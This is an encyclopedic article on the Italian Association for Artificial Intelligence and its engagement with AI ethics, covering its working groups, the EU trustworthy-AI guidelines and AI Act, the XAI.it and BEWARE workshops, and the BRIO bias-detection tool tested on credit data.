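# The Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA) on AI Ethics, Trustworthy AI and Society

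## AIxIA, its working groups and the European idea of trustworthy AI

The Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA, from Associazione Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale) is the scientific society of AI researchers in Italy. Researchers and university professors founded it as a nonprofit in 1988, and its seat is at the National Research Council (CNR) in Rome. Most of its work is technical and consists of an annual conference, a journal, prizes and summer schools. Since about 2018, its officers and members have also spoken publicly about work, gender, sustainability and law. The annual conference has hosted workshops on explainability and bias (XAI.it and BEWARE), and the association has sent written advice to the Italian parliament.

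### Members, board and presidents

Under AIxIA's statute (*Statuto*), individuals with a scientific, professional or personal interest in AI can apply to join, as can companies and other organisations. Every member has one vote. The general assembly elects a board of eight to sixteen people for two years, and the board chooses one of its own members as president. The association's purpose is to promote study and research in AI and its applications, partly by supporting policymaking. The statute does not mention ethics, but its wording on policymaking is broad enough to cover a submission to parliament.

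Under the statute, a board decision on an agenda item counts as the board's official position. Decisions require a simple majority of those present, with at least five members in the meeting. An interview with the president, a member's article or a paper at a workshop hosted by AIxIA is not an official position by itself. By contrast, AIxIA's *Rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2024), a submission to the Chamber of Deputies, has the board's name in its heading.

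Piero Poccianti, who came from the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena rather than a university, was president from 2017 to December 2021. Gianluigi Greco, now rector of the University of Calabria, followed him. On 13 January 2026, AIxIA (2026) announced the election of Andrea Orlandini, a CNR researcher who works on automated planning and on how people and robots interact. Two other officers do research close to the social side of AI. Gabriella Cortellessa, the secretary, studies the technology's impact on society and support for older people, and Roberto Micalizio, the treasurer, works on software that is "accountable by design".

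### The 2019 guidelines and the AI Act

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in June 2018, with 52 independent experts from academia, industry and civil society, according to the Commission's release in Wired-Gov, *European Commission takes forward expert group's AI guidelines*. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December and took comments until 18 January 2019, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI due to be finalised* (2019). AIxIA's online archive, *Download*, includes a comment on the draft European guidelines for an ethical AI among its papers for 2019.

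The final version of the guidelines came out on 8 April 2019 and is not binding. In it, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that the opinions were its own and not an official position of the Commission. The plan was for companies and others to endorse the guidelines voluntarily.

Francesca Pratesi and Umberto Straccia summarise the guidelines in a handbook entry, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. A trustworthy AI system should be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. Each of these three components is necessary but not sufficient on its own. The experts said little about lawfulness because they assumed that existing law applies. They added ethics because law can lag behind technology, and robustness because a system built with good intentions can still do unintended harm.

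The guidelines then set out four principles rooted in fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy means that a system should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm requires particular care where one side has more power or information than the other, as an employer has over an employee. Fairness means distributing benefits and burdens justly and protecting people from discrimination. Explicability means being open about what a system does and, as far as possible, explaining its decisions to the people they affect, who otherwise cannot contest them. The experts conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output. For these "black box" cases they proposed other measures, such as traceability, audits and clear communication about what the system can do.

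From the principles the group derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people keep their rights and their ability to choose, and humans supervise the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, has a fallback plan and gives accurate, reproducible results;
- privacy and data governance: the data are sound, and there are limits on who can see them;
- transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know what the system can and cannot do;
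- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: designers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible and involve the people it touches;
- societal and environmental wellbeing: the effects on nature, social life and democracy count too;
- accountability: auditors can examine the system, someone reports its harms, and those harmed can obtain redress.

Under the guidelines, developers should build these requirements into their systems, and organisations that deploy a system should check that it meets them. Users and the wider public should know about the requirements and be able to insist on them. An assessment list at the end of the guidelines turns the requirements into practical checks, which the later ALTAI tool develops further.

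The AI Act, the EU's binding regulation, imposes legal duties that increase with the risk of a system's use and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione UE pubblica le prime linee guida delle IA* (2026) reported that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 covered high-risk systems in two categories, product safety and eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, workforce management, essential services, law enforcement, migration and customs, and justice.

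### The working groups

AIxIA addresses particular themes through standing working groups. Under its internal rules, the *Regolamento*, the board creates a group on its own initiative or at the reasoned request of at least ten members. Any member can join. The board appoints the coordinators, who must give it a detailed report at least once a year. Groups have no financial autonomy, and the board can dissolve one that has been inactive for a year.

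The menu on AIxIA's website lists twelve working groups, none with ethics in its name. Seven cover core technical areas of AI: argumentation, natural language processing, robotics, machine learning, knowledge representation, multi-agent systems, and economic paradigms and strategic reasoning. The other five cover applications in ageing, cybersecurity, healthcare, cultural heritage and business process management.

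Outside the menu there is one more group with its own page, "Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Intelligence", or FIL-AIxIA. Its coordinators are Fabrizio Giacomelli of the company Mediavoice and Silvano Tagliagambe of the University of Sassari. AIxIA gives it six aims:

1. to clarify the concepts and terms of AI, starting from the philosophical theories behind it;
2. to investigate the ethics and social effects of AI;
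3. to consider how AI changes education and knowledge, including gaps in teachers' AI skills;
4. to speculate about possible futures, among them the merging of humans and machines;
5. to help build a philosophy of AI as a branch of its own;
6. to bring philosophers, computer scientists, engineers, social scientists, linguists and lawyers into conversation.

The aim on ethics is the most specific statement on the subject in the association's structure. It covers privacy, surveillance, accountability for automated decisions, jobs, inequality, access to information, polarisation and the use of AI for social good. Much of this overlaps with the HLEG's requirements on privacy, accountability and societal wellbeing, though the working group does not refer to them.

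The group has a senior membership of eighteen, coordinators included, among them Poccianti and Greco, the two presidents before Orlandini. Only one activity is on record, though the group may meet without advertising it. This was an online event, "Artificial Intelligence: definitions, warnings and applications", which another organisation, SGI, hosted on the morning of 1 April 2025 as part of the All Digital Week. Giacomelli spoke alongside Luca Sambucci of AIxIA's industrial board, Fabio Del Frate of the University of Rome Tor Vergata, and SGI's president, Fulvio Ananasso. The event was advertised as a discussion of what intelligence is, which fits the group's aim of conceptual clarification better than its aim on ethics.

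The group on Artificial Intelligence for an Ageing Society (AIxAS) has a much longer history, dating from 2010. Its coordinators are Cortellessa, Francesca Gasparini of the University of Milano-Bicocca and Francesca Fracasso of the CNR. In AIxIA's *AIxAS*, the group presents itself as a multidisciplinary point of reference on population ageing and its social, economic and technological consequences. It held nine workshops at AIxIA conferences between 2010 and 2020, and AIxIA's conference programmes for 2021 and 2022 include further editions. The 2021 organisers wanted public institutions and industry to take part as well as researchers.

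The group focuses on how robots, assistive technology, tools against cognitive decline and monitoring systems for active ageing can support independent living, ageing well and social inclusion. This is work on AI and society, but the group describes it almost wholly in terms of benefits. Monitoring older people also raises questions of privacy and autonomy, which the group's statement of purpose does not mention.

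The working group "Economic Paradigms and Strategic Reasoning" seems to deal with incentives and computation, judging by the closest activity at the AIxIA conference, the *Workshop on Strategies, Prediction, Interaction, and Reasoning in Italy* (SPIRIT). The organisers do not present the workshop as the group's own, so the link rests on the shared subject. Nicola Gatti and Aniello Murano, who is now one of AIxIA's two vice-presidents, organised it in 2022 with AIxIA's support, bringing together computer scientists and microeconomists. The topics included game theory, mechanism design (how to set rules, say for an auction, so that self-interested participants produce a good result) and social choice (how to combine many people's preferences). Further editions took place in Rome and Bolzano, and the *4th Workshop on Strategies, Prediction, Interaction, and Reasoning in Italy* was announced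 for Perugia in 2026 with the same programme.

### Public events, 2018 to 2021

AIxIA has given ethics more room in its public events than in its working groups, especially during Poccianti's presidency. In early 2018 it posted several items for a general audience, including "Lavoro e Intelligenza Artificiale" (work and AI) on 27 March and a February item whose title suggested that the problem is our own intelligence. AIxIA's *Verbale della riunione del Direttivo* (2018), the board minutes of 31 May, records that Poccianti reported a good turnout of university and secondary-school students at an event in Florence and mentioned his talk at an upcoming workshop on the risks, opportunities and applications of AI.

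At its meeting on 28 September 2018, the AIxIA board confirmed its support for CLAIRE, an initiative for European AI research, according to the minutes (*Verbale della riunione del Direttivo*). It also discussed whom to put forward for a group of 30 experts that was to advise the Ministry of Economic Development on AI, and offered letters of support to members who wished to apply. A public evening that AIxIA called "Angels and Demons of Artificial Intelligence" took place in Trento in November.

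The 2020 conference had a session on gender in AI and another on young people's views of AI ethics. AIxIA posted both on 16 December. In the title of the second session, the organisers asked whether the issue is the ethics of AI or human ethics, then gave the floor to young people with a pun, capitalising the *ai* in *ai ragazzi* ("to the kids").

The gender theme returned on 13 July 2021 in an online morning event, which AIxIA presented on its 2021 conference website. The organisers aimed it at company heads and at personnel and innovation managers. In AIxIA's *Intelligenza Artificiale e impatti di genere*, they argued that algorithms increasingly govern work and life, and that society cannot leave the ethics of algorithmic choices wholly to technicians. Most technicians, developers and heads of large corporations are men, and any algorithm that learns or generalises may hide a bias, even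 one its makers built in without noticing. They concluded that women must take part in designing these systems.

The argument combines two aims that the HLEG put under one requirement, avoiding unfair bias and involving the people a system affects. Justice is reason enough for half the population to help shape the technology, but the claim that mixed teams will make less biased systems needs evidence. The organisers offered none, and they referred to well-known cases of discrimination without naming one. A system can also pick up bias from historical data regardless of who writes the code, so changing the team would have to be combined with checks on the data and the results.

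On 16 November 2021 AIxIA held an evening event on AI legislation in Milan with Assoetica, an ethics association, and Casa della Cultura, a cultural centre. The organisers argued that AI's economic weight and effect on democracy make legislation necessary, and proposed to compare the rules of the United States, China and the EU. Their main point was that people expect such rules both to help industry and research and to defend civil rights and free will, two aims that diverge politically. The speakers included Poccianti, the philosopher Anna Rosa Buttarelli and Steven Umbrello of Delft University of Technology.

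On the same conference website, AIxIA advertised an event on AI for selecting, managing and developing staff by Assintel, a trade association of IT companies. Poccianti and the conference chair, Stefania Bandini, welcomed the participants. Assintel's announcement described AI as an assistant to companies and did not mention discrimination, although managing workers is now one of the eight high-risk areas in the Commission's draft guidelines.

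### The 2021 book on sustainable development

The most substantial of these public efforts is *L'intelligenza artificiale per lo sviluppo sostenibile* (artificial intelligence for sustainable development). Ferilli, Girardi, Musto, Paolini, Poccianti, Pochettino and Semeraro wrote it, and CNR Edizioni published it in the summer of 2021. QuotidianoPiù (2023) credits the book to AIxIA and other bodies, with support from the Foreign Ministry. The book is therefore more closely tied to the association than a member's private article, though that credit is not the same as a board vote.

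Its thesis, as AMPEL's *Intelligenza artificiale per la sostenibilità* puts it in the notice of a public presentation, is that people fear AI for the wrong reason. The present crisis comes from a socio-economic model that has to bring wellbeing to 7.6 billion people without destroying the planet, and AI is one of the most powerful tools for the task. The authors then go through the 17 Sustainable Development Goals in the UN's 2030 Agenda. Marina Rallo sets out the result in LUMSA's *CNR's analysis of the introduction of AI*. The Agenda, the authors object, names goals without indicators of cost, so a government may reach one goal at the expense of another. For each goal they pair a use of AI with a danger, as in these examples:

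| Goal | What AI could do | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Measure poverty with satellite data and phone apps | More unemployment; less access to insurance for the poor |
| Education | Relieve teachers of paperwork | One-size-fits-all thinking |
| Gender equality | Detect bias and help the study of stereotypes | Stronger stereotypes |
| Clean water | Reduce water use, for instance in farming | Water wasted in making devices |
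| Decent work | Leave workers the more creative tasks | Gains for a few instead of all stakeholders |
| Partnership | Spread a culture of sustainability through debate | Blaming machines for our situation |

Many of the dangers come from who owns the technology and what they want from it, as the thesis would suggest. Others are physical, such as the water and energy that devices and networks consume. Rallo's pairs include no estimates of size, so a reader cannot tell whether smart farming saves more water than the devices use. The authors find the same gap in the Agenda.

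The authors were wary of regulation, fearing that a proliferation of laws against inappropriate behaviour would also obstruct good uses. They also described AI as a "declarative" technology, in which the programmer states the problem, the constraints and the context, and the machine invents the algorithm. On this view, much depends on how well people state the problem. The description suits systems that reason from explicit rules better than machine learning, where a model can absorb patterns from its data that nobody stated. The organisers of the gender event in July 2021 made much the same point about unnoticed bias. People in AIxIA's circle held different views on regulation that year, and the Milan evening in November, with Poccianti among the speakers, started from the need for legislation.

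### Under the 2026 board

By the summer of 2026, Orlandini's board had not added an ethics group to AIxIA's list of working groups. The news and events AIxIA listed for the year were a business forum in Milan in April, a spring series of research seminars, summer schools, prizes and the annual conference, set for 6 to 9 October in Perugia. Regulation was on the program of one event, *Businesses in the Age of AI*, a meeting for companies, government agencies and nonprofits planned for the afternoon before the conference. It was to open with a session on the technological and regulatory landscape of AI, followed by company success stories and a round table between academia and industry.

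## The conference workshops on explainability, bias and ethics

Most of the AIxIA-related technical research on explainability and bias appears in two workshop series at the association's annual conference. XAI.it began in 2020 and covers explainability, which the HLEG guidelines place under transparency. BEWARE began in 2022 and covers bias, risk and machine ethics as well. Researchers propose and run the workshops. Under AIxIA's *Call for Workshop Proposals* (2026), organisers of a new workshop submit a description, a list of possible reviewers and an estimate of the number of papers, while organisers of a traditional workshop need only notify the conference. Each workshop's programme committee reviews the submissions, so the papers present their authors' views rather than the association's.

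### XAI.it and the right to an explanation

Musto (2020), in *Call for Papers*, explained the reasons for the first workshop. Early AI systems were easy to interpret, but deep neural networks have so many layers and parameters that people cannot follow how they reach a result. The usual evaluation methods favour accuracy over transparency. AI was also spreading into medicine, finance and legal decisions, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had strengthened the demand for systems that people can scrutinise. The organisers wanted to know how to reconcile the need for effective systems with a right to transparency and interpretability.

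Cataldo Musto and Giovanni Semeraro of the University of Bari, who also co-wrote the 2021 book on sustainable development, organised the workshop with Salvatore Ruggieri of the University of Pisa and Daniele Magazzeni of the bank JP Morgan. It took place online in November 2020. *Italian Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI.it)*, a page in the computer science index dblp, lists further proceedings for Udine in 2022, Rome in 2023 and Bolzano in 2024. It lists none for 2021, but the Udine workshop was the third, so a second probably took place without its own proceedings. Musto and Semeraro have edited every volume with changing colleagues, several from Pisa.

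The list of topics has grown as the law and the technology have changed. XAI.it (2023) named the AI Act alongside the GDPR as a source of users' right to an explanation. It also added fairness and bias audits, and explanations that protect privacy. An undated call on the XAI.it website adds transparent language models and justifying what generative AI produces, and keeps the founding question in almost the same words.

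In *XAI.it 2024*, Polignano, Musto and colleagues (2024) made language models the main theme of the 2024 edition. They argued that such a model generates text by predicting likely sequences of words and has no built-in way to verify the result. Invented facts and biased language are hard to detect without explanations.

The six papers they summarise shifted less than the theme did. Only one examines the inside of language models. Gjinika and colleagues tested three models at different stages of training and found that they learned most of their general grammar early, while recognising humour was harder. Castellano and colleagues used language models to explain a classifier that tells AI-generated art from original works. The other four dealt with bias in personnel software, contracts that reward developers for ethical behaviour, battery capacity, and a mathematical analysis of networks that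 read handwritten digits.

### Measuring an image classifier against the shape of an object

*A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification*, a paper from the 2023 edition by Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi of the Politecnico di Milano, aims to give a whole model a single interpretability score, so that someone choosing among equally accurate models could pick the most transparent. The approach starts from heat maps, a common way to explain image classifiers, which people usually inspect one at a time. The maps are made with Grad-CAM, which takes a picture that a network has labelled, say, "parachute". It calculates how strongly the network's score for "parachute" depends on each region of its last map of visual features, and colours the regions accordingly.

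They needed a standard for a good heat map, and chose the shape of the object, because earlier research had found that people rely heavily on shape when they recognise things. The method has four steps:

1. Mark by hand the full area of the object in each test picture.
2. Turn the heat map into a black-and-white mask by keeping only the pixels above a certain intensity. Repeat this for a series of rising cut-offs, 0.05 apart.
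3. For each cut-off, compare the mask with the hand-marked area using the Tversky index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
4. Average the index over all pictures, plot it against the cut-off and take the area under the curve as the model's score.

The Tversky index is a fraction:

overlap ÷ (overlap + *a* × background pixels in the mask + *b* × object pixels missing from the mask)

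The two weights add up to 1. A large *a* punishes a mask that spills into the background, which the authors call a focus on precision. A large *b* punishes a mask that leaves out part of the object, a focus on recall. (In the authors' printed formula the weights sit the other way round, but their own inspection of the heat maps agrees with the version given here.)

The team took five well-known networks and trained them further on Imagenette, a set of 9,469 pictures in ten easy classes such as churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. All five then reached between 96% and 99% accuracy on pictures held back from training. For the test itself the authors collected 307 new pictures from the web and used the 300 that every network labelled correctly. The scores were as follows:

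| Network | Focus on precision | Balanced | Focus on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| VGG16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| ViT-Base | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The authors judged MobileNet the best overall because its heat maps stayed closest to the object and its score fell only slightly when the evaluation emphasised recall. InceptionV3 had the highest recall because its maps covered large areas, often larger than the object. Networks with almost the same accuracy thus produced very different heat maps, which supports the authors' point that accuracy alone is a poor guide to transparency.

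The low scores of ViT-Base are harder to interpret. It is the only one of the five networks built from transformer blocks instead of convolutional layers, and Grad-CAM was originally designed for convolutional layers, so the method may partly explain the low scores. The researchers noticed that for some parachute pictures ViT-Base's heat map covered the parachute and for others only the background. But sky is a reasonable clue to a parachute, and a network that uses it is not necessarily more opaque than one that uses the parachute's outline. The score measures agreement with a standard that the researchers chose, and they did not test whether the maps helped people understand the networks. They called the work a proof of concept and suggested a larger study with many human participants.

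A year later, Castellano and colleagues used the same kind of heat map in their work on art. According to Polignano and colleagues, they gave the maps for 100 pictures, half of them AI-generated, to three models that handle both images and text, and had the models write explanations. They then measured how well each text fitted the map and the classifier's label. Lay readers can understand a sentence more easily than a heat map, but generating the text adds a second opaque model, and the text can describe the highlighted area well without giving the classifier's actual reason.

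### BEWARE and the case for logic

The organisers of three workshops merged them in 2022 to form BEWARE (BEWARE, 2022). BRIO dealt with bias, risk and opacity in AI, ME&E-LP with the role of logic programming in machine ethics and explainability, and AWARE AI with ethics and AI as a two-way relationship. In logic programming, a form of the "declarative" approach in the 2021 book, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer derives what follows from them.

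Francesca Alessandra Lisi, a computer scientist in Bari and one of the organisers, made the case for logic in the latest call for papers, *CfP BEWARE-26 co-located with AIxIA 2026 (Perugia, 6-9 October 2026)*. Lisi (2026) argues that people can easily understand logical rules, and that rules are well suited to representing causes, which are crucial to ethical decisions. Suppose a lender's system contains the rule "refuse credit to anyone with two unpaid loans". Customers and regulators can read the rule and object to it, whereas a neural network contains no list of rules for them to inspect. A program can also search the whole set of rules for contradictions, or for any rule that mentions gender. If the system turns someone down, it can trace the refusal to the rule about unpaid loans and to the applicant's two loans.

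Somebody still has to choose the rules and translate words like "harm" or "unfair" into conditions that a computer can test. A readable rule may also be unjust, for instance if one group has more unpaid loans because employers have long underpaid it. The organisers accept part of this objection, stating in their calls for 2024 and 2026 that logic has to be combined with clear concepts and with social and economic analysis of the setting where people use a system.

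The first joint workshop took place in Udine on 2 December 2022. D'Asaro (2022), in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Bias, Ethical AI, Explainability*, reports 13 accepted papers, five long and eight short, in three sessions: "Logic for AI", "Technical Approaches to XAI" and "Conceptual Views". Lisi gave the invited talk, on ethics and gender in responsible research. The workshop brought together several disciplines. Boella, D'Asaro and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Bias, Ethical AI, Explainability*, came from departments of computer science, philosophy and human sciences in four universities.

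Teresa Scantamburlo of the University of Venice spoke on "Moral Exercises for Responsible AI" at the second BEWARE workshop, held in Rome on 6 November 2023 (Boella, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2024, *BEWARE 2023*). The programme committee accepted nine of eleven submissions, according to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Bias, Ethical AI, Explainability*, so acceptance is only a weak sign of quality. BEWARE also welcomes work in progress and papers already published elsewhere, so it is better seen as a place to try out ideas.

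The third edition took place in Bolzano on 26 November 2024. *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Bias, Ethical AI, Explainability*, edited by Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues (2024), has one session on bias, fairness and trust and another on ethical decision-making. There was no edition in 2025, evidently because there was no conference that year. AIxIA counts its 2024 conference as the 23rd and its 2026 conference as the 24th.

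The organisers planned the fourth edition for the Perugia conference in October 2026, with papers due by 15 July. BEWARE (2026) lists the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (SIpEIA) and a doctoral programme of universities in Pavia, Milan and Pisa among the bodies connected with the workshop. The topics are nearly the same as in 2022. Unlike XAI.it, BEWARE has not added language models to its topics, although a general heading such as "Explainable AI" could cover them.

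### The BRIO project's bias detector

Rules are of limited help with a model that is already trained on data and contains no rules to read, but one can still examine its results. *BRIOxAlkemy* (Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2023), presented at the Rome workshop, describes a tool that takes this approach. BRIO is also a research project, funded by the Italian university ministry and closely tied to the logic group in the University of Milan's philosophy department. Its partner Alkemy is a company with a department for deep learning and big data. Two of the tool's seven authors, Fabio Aurelio D'Asaro and Giuseppe Primiero, also co-edited the workshop's proceedings.

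The BRIO tool is intended for developers and data scientists who want to test their own systems. The user uploads a table that lists each person's characteristics, such as age, gender and education, and the model's output for that person. The user then marks one characteristic as sensitive. The tool does not require access to the inside of the model or information about which outputs were correct.

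It lets the user compare the model's outputs with an ideal, such as every age group obtaining credit equally often, or compare groups with each other. It offers two measures for comparing groups. The simpler one, total variation distance, is the difference between the rates at which the two groups receive a given output, if the model has only two possible outputs. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which comes from information theory, compares each group's pattern of outputs with the average of the two patterns and gives smaller values for the same gap. Both measures range from 0 (identical treatment) to 1.

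With more than two groups, the tool compares every pair, and the user chooses whether to use the largest, smallest or average distance. The largest distance corresponds to the worst case, while the average can hide one badly treated group among several that the model treats alike.

A distance above a threshold produces a warning. Users can fix the threshold themselves or let the tool calculate it, in which case it lies between 0.005 and 0.05. The calculation depends on three things:

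- **The user's choice of rigour.** "High" limits the threshold to the range from 0.005 to 0.0275, and "low" to the range from 0.0275 to 0.05.
- **The number of groups.** With many groups, a bias can spread over them in small portions, so the threshold falls.
- **The number of people in the two groups.** The threshold falls as the groups grow, because larger numbers give more reliable rates. Among 40 people, a single person already makes a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

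The threshold is a weighted average of the upper and lower limits of the chosen range. The weight on the lower limit is the number of groups multiplied by the number of people. This product must be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but Coraglia and colleagues do not give the scaling.

After a warning, the tool can divide the groups further by other characteristics and repeat the comparison to see whether something other than the sensitive characteristic accounts for the gap. By default, it does this only in subgroups of at least 30 people.

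In an invented example, a bank's model assesses 500 men and 500 women and labels 60 men (12%) and 80 women (16%) as likely to default. The total variation distance is 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04. With high rigour the threshold cannot exceed 0.0275, so the tool issues a warning. With low rigour it may or may not, depending on where the threshold falls between 0.0275 and 0.05. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same figures is about 0.0024, below even the strictest automatic threshold, so a user who picks that measure gets no warning.

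Now suppose that 100 of the men and 150 of the women have missed a payment. The bank's model flags 44% of those with a missed payment and 4% of the others, whatever their gender. It therefore flags 44 + 16 = 60 men and 66 + 14 = 80 women, the same totals as above. The distance is zero within each subgroup, and missed payments account for the whole gap.

### Tests on credit data

The paper tests the tool on three models of different strength, trained to predict defaults among credit card customers in Taiwan. It compares predictions for men and women using the total variation distance. The reported distances are 0.0138, 0.0158 and 0.0278, and none triggered a warning under low rigour. The largest would have triggered one under high rigour, so the absence of warnings depended partly on the setting. The paper also suggests that more powerful models produce more skewed predictions, but the experiment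 cannot support that conclusion, and the text is inconsistent about which model had the largest distance.

With education as the sensitive characteristic, all three models triggered a warning, but the paper questioned whether education should be treated as sensitive. It then treated customers' payment status, the strongest predictor of default in the data, as sensitive and found much larger distances. A large distance may therefore mean only that the model uses a relevant piece of information. The paper also compared men and women separately for each payment status, and the distances varied greatly between subgroups, especially for the strongest model. An overall figure can thus conceal differences within subgroups as well as exaggerate them.

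The tool gained a risk score in 2024. In *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024), Coraglia, Genco and colleagues worked with the credit information company CRIF and applied the tool to a standard German data set of 1,000 borrowers. The score combines all the warnings for gender, age and nationality into one number. A warning counts for more if it concerns many people or the distance is far above the threshold. Users can also give more weight to gaps between broad groups or to gaps between people who are alike in most other respects.

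The score was 0.00584 for the model's predictions and 0.00566 for the actual defaults in the data. Because the two were so close, the paper concluded that the model was sufficiently fair and added no significant bias. The separate figures for age and nationality are less reassuring. For age, the score rose from 0.00617 in the data to 0.00946 in the model, an increase of about half, while for nationality it fell from 0.01054 to 0.00720. The improvement for nationality offset the deterioration for age. Judging the model against the data also favours the model, since past lending and inequality may have shaped who defaulted.

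They then compared the risk score with the lender's profit at different cut-offs for granting credit, and found a good balance at a credit score of about 620. They based the profit figures on a simple assumption about losses, which they call strong. Newer tools for the same task include the Python toolkit in *humancompatible.detect* (2025).

### From a measured difference to an injustice

In the invented example, the bank might argue that its model treats equal payment records equally. A critic might answer that women missed more payments because they earned less, and that the model passes this disadvantage on. Both accept the same numbers but disagree about which differences between people should count when a bank lends money, and no threshold can settle that. The paper on the tool uses the term "sensitive feature" instead of the usual "protected attribute" to avoid giving the work a normative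 connotation.

A clean result also proves little by itself. Because the tool ignores which predictions were correct, it can miss a model that flags equal shares of men and women but is wrong far more often about the women. It cannot test for a characteristic missing from the table, such as ethnic origin where a bank does not record it, and by default it skips small subgroups. The tool also does not correct the problems it finds, and according to the paper, its analysis does not necessarily show a developer where to intervene.

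A warning is still a useful reason to look closer, and it gives people outside the company a figure to ask about. People who can weigh the law and the circumstances should decide whether the difference is discrimination. AIxIA similarly advised parliament that discrimination cannot be reduced to a technical requirement.

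## Italian researchers in European work on trustworthy AI, and the 2023 letter on the AI Act

Italian researchers have worked on trustworthy AI in several European bodies, mostly as individuals. In November 2023, AIxIA itself asked the Italian government to support binding rules on foundation models in the AI Act by signing the open letter *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023).

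### Italians in the expert group and the research networks

The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) list the group's members as of its first meeting, on 27 June 2018. Four are Italian. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher, and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM, attended. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and Stefano Quintarelli, an internet entrepreneur and former member of the Italian parliament, sent apologies.

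None of the four seems to have held office in AIxIA. Rossi's field is the closest to the association's. The Computer History Museum's biography, *Francesca Rossi*, describes her as a professor on leave from the University of Padova who works on collective decision-making and AI ethics and has been president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It mentions no post in AIxIA, though she may have been an ordinary member.

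Rossi is also a fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of national societies that includes AIxIA as its Italian member. EurAI dates from 1982, took its present name in 2015, and organises the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork was president of EurAI during the HLEG's term and attended the group's first meeting. This gave AIxIA at most an indirect link to the group, since nothing suggests that O'Sullivan represented the national societies there.

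Two European research networks connect Italian laboratories with the same circle. One is TAILOR, an EU-funded project that combines learning, optimisation and reasoning to work on trustworthy AI. Its coordinator, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, was a member of the HLEG. Pratesi and Straccia, both of the CNR in Pisa, summarised the guidelines for TAILOR's handbook in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The handbook covers the seven requirements in separate chapters, so researchers can start from the experts' list to find out what "accountability" or "robustness" means in technical terms.

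CLAIRE, which AIxIA's board supported in 2018, is a confederation of European AI laboratories. Philipp Slusallek, one of its founders, also sat on the HLEG. On the Italian side, Maria Paola Bonacina's entry among the signatories of the 2023 letter lists her as the contact person for the University of Verona's computer science department.

Teresa Scantamburlo, who spoke at the BEWARE workshop in 2023, helped pilot the HLEG guidelines and has been a member of the working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Trieste Next's *Teresa Scantamburlo*.

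### Who answered the Commission's consultations

Rugani (2023) reports in *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* that the HLEG had received 506 contributions on its draft guidelines by 1 February 2019. The experts changed the text considerably, adding the requirement on society and the environment, paying more attention to the workplace, and including a section on conflicts between principles. They also dropped a principle called "do good", because it could not be a moral imperative in every case, for instance in fundamental research.

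De Martin (2018) started a mailing-list discussion, *European expert group seeks feedback on draft ethics guidelines*, on the day the draft was published. One participant said that Quintarelli had hoped for an Italian contribution. The participant wanted the guidelines to state that software can never relieve a person of legal responsibility. He also objected to placing "do good" on the same level as "do no harm", which he thought should come first, as in medicine. He planned to translate his comments and send them to the Commission.

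AIxIA's archive holds a comment on the draft, but it is uncertain whether the board approved it or whether anyone sent it to the Commission. There is also no known AIxIA reply to the Commission's next large consultation, on its White Paper on AI, which ran from February to June 2020. One could exist among the 1,215 contributions, 152 of which came from academic and research institutions. Of all respondents, 42% wanted a new legal framework for AI, 33% thought existing law might need changes, and 3% considered existing law sufficient.

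### Is trustworthy AI an industry narrative?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the HLEG, attacked the guidelines when they came out in April 2019. He called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, so the term draws attention away from those who build and use the machines. He also objected that the guidelines set no non-negotiable limits, and suspected that the ethics debate served mainly to make a large investment strategy look good. He still thought the guidelines were better than anything the United States or China had produced.

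The group's composition gives the objection some support. In a parliamentary answer for the Commission, Breton (2022) said the group had 50 members in its final form, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public authorities. Some of the academics also had ties to industry. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, Floridi declared funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles, and Renda held a chair named after Google at the College of Europe. Such ties are a reason to read the guidelines critically, but they are not evidence of who shaped any particular sentence.

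Besides Metzinger, the critics inside the group included Fanny Hidvegi, who worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now. In June 2019, Access Now called for concrete policies instead of the promotion of "so-called 'trustworthy AI'".

Quintarelli rejected many of Metzinger's statements as false and offensive. Months earlier, in the mailing-list discussion, he had described the experts' work as an input for policymakers rather than a decision. He compared it to telling a family that a trip to Rome costs 80 euros and leaving them to decide whether to go.

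The European Commission says the seven requirements guided its later legislative steps. Rugani reports that, in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission derived the duties for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had by then tried out. The proposal also contained the kind of firm limits that Metzinger had found lacking. It would ban certain manipulative techniques, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition and similar identification by the police in public places.

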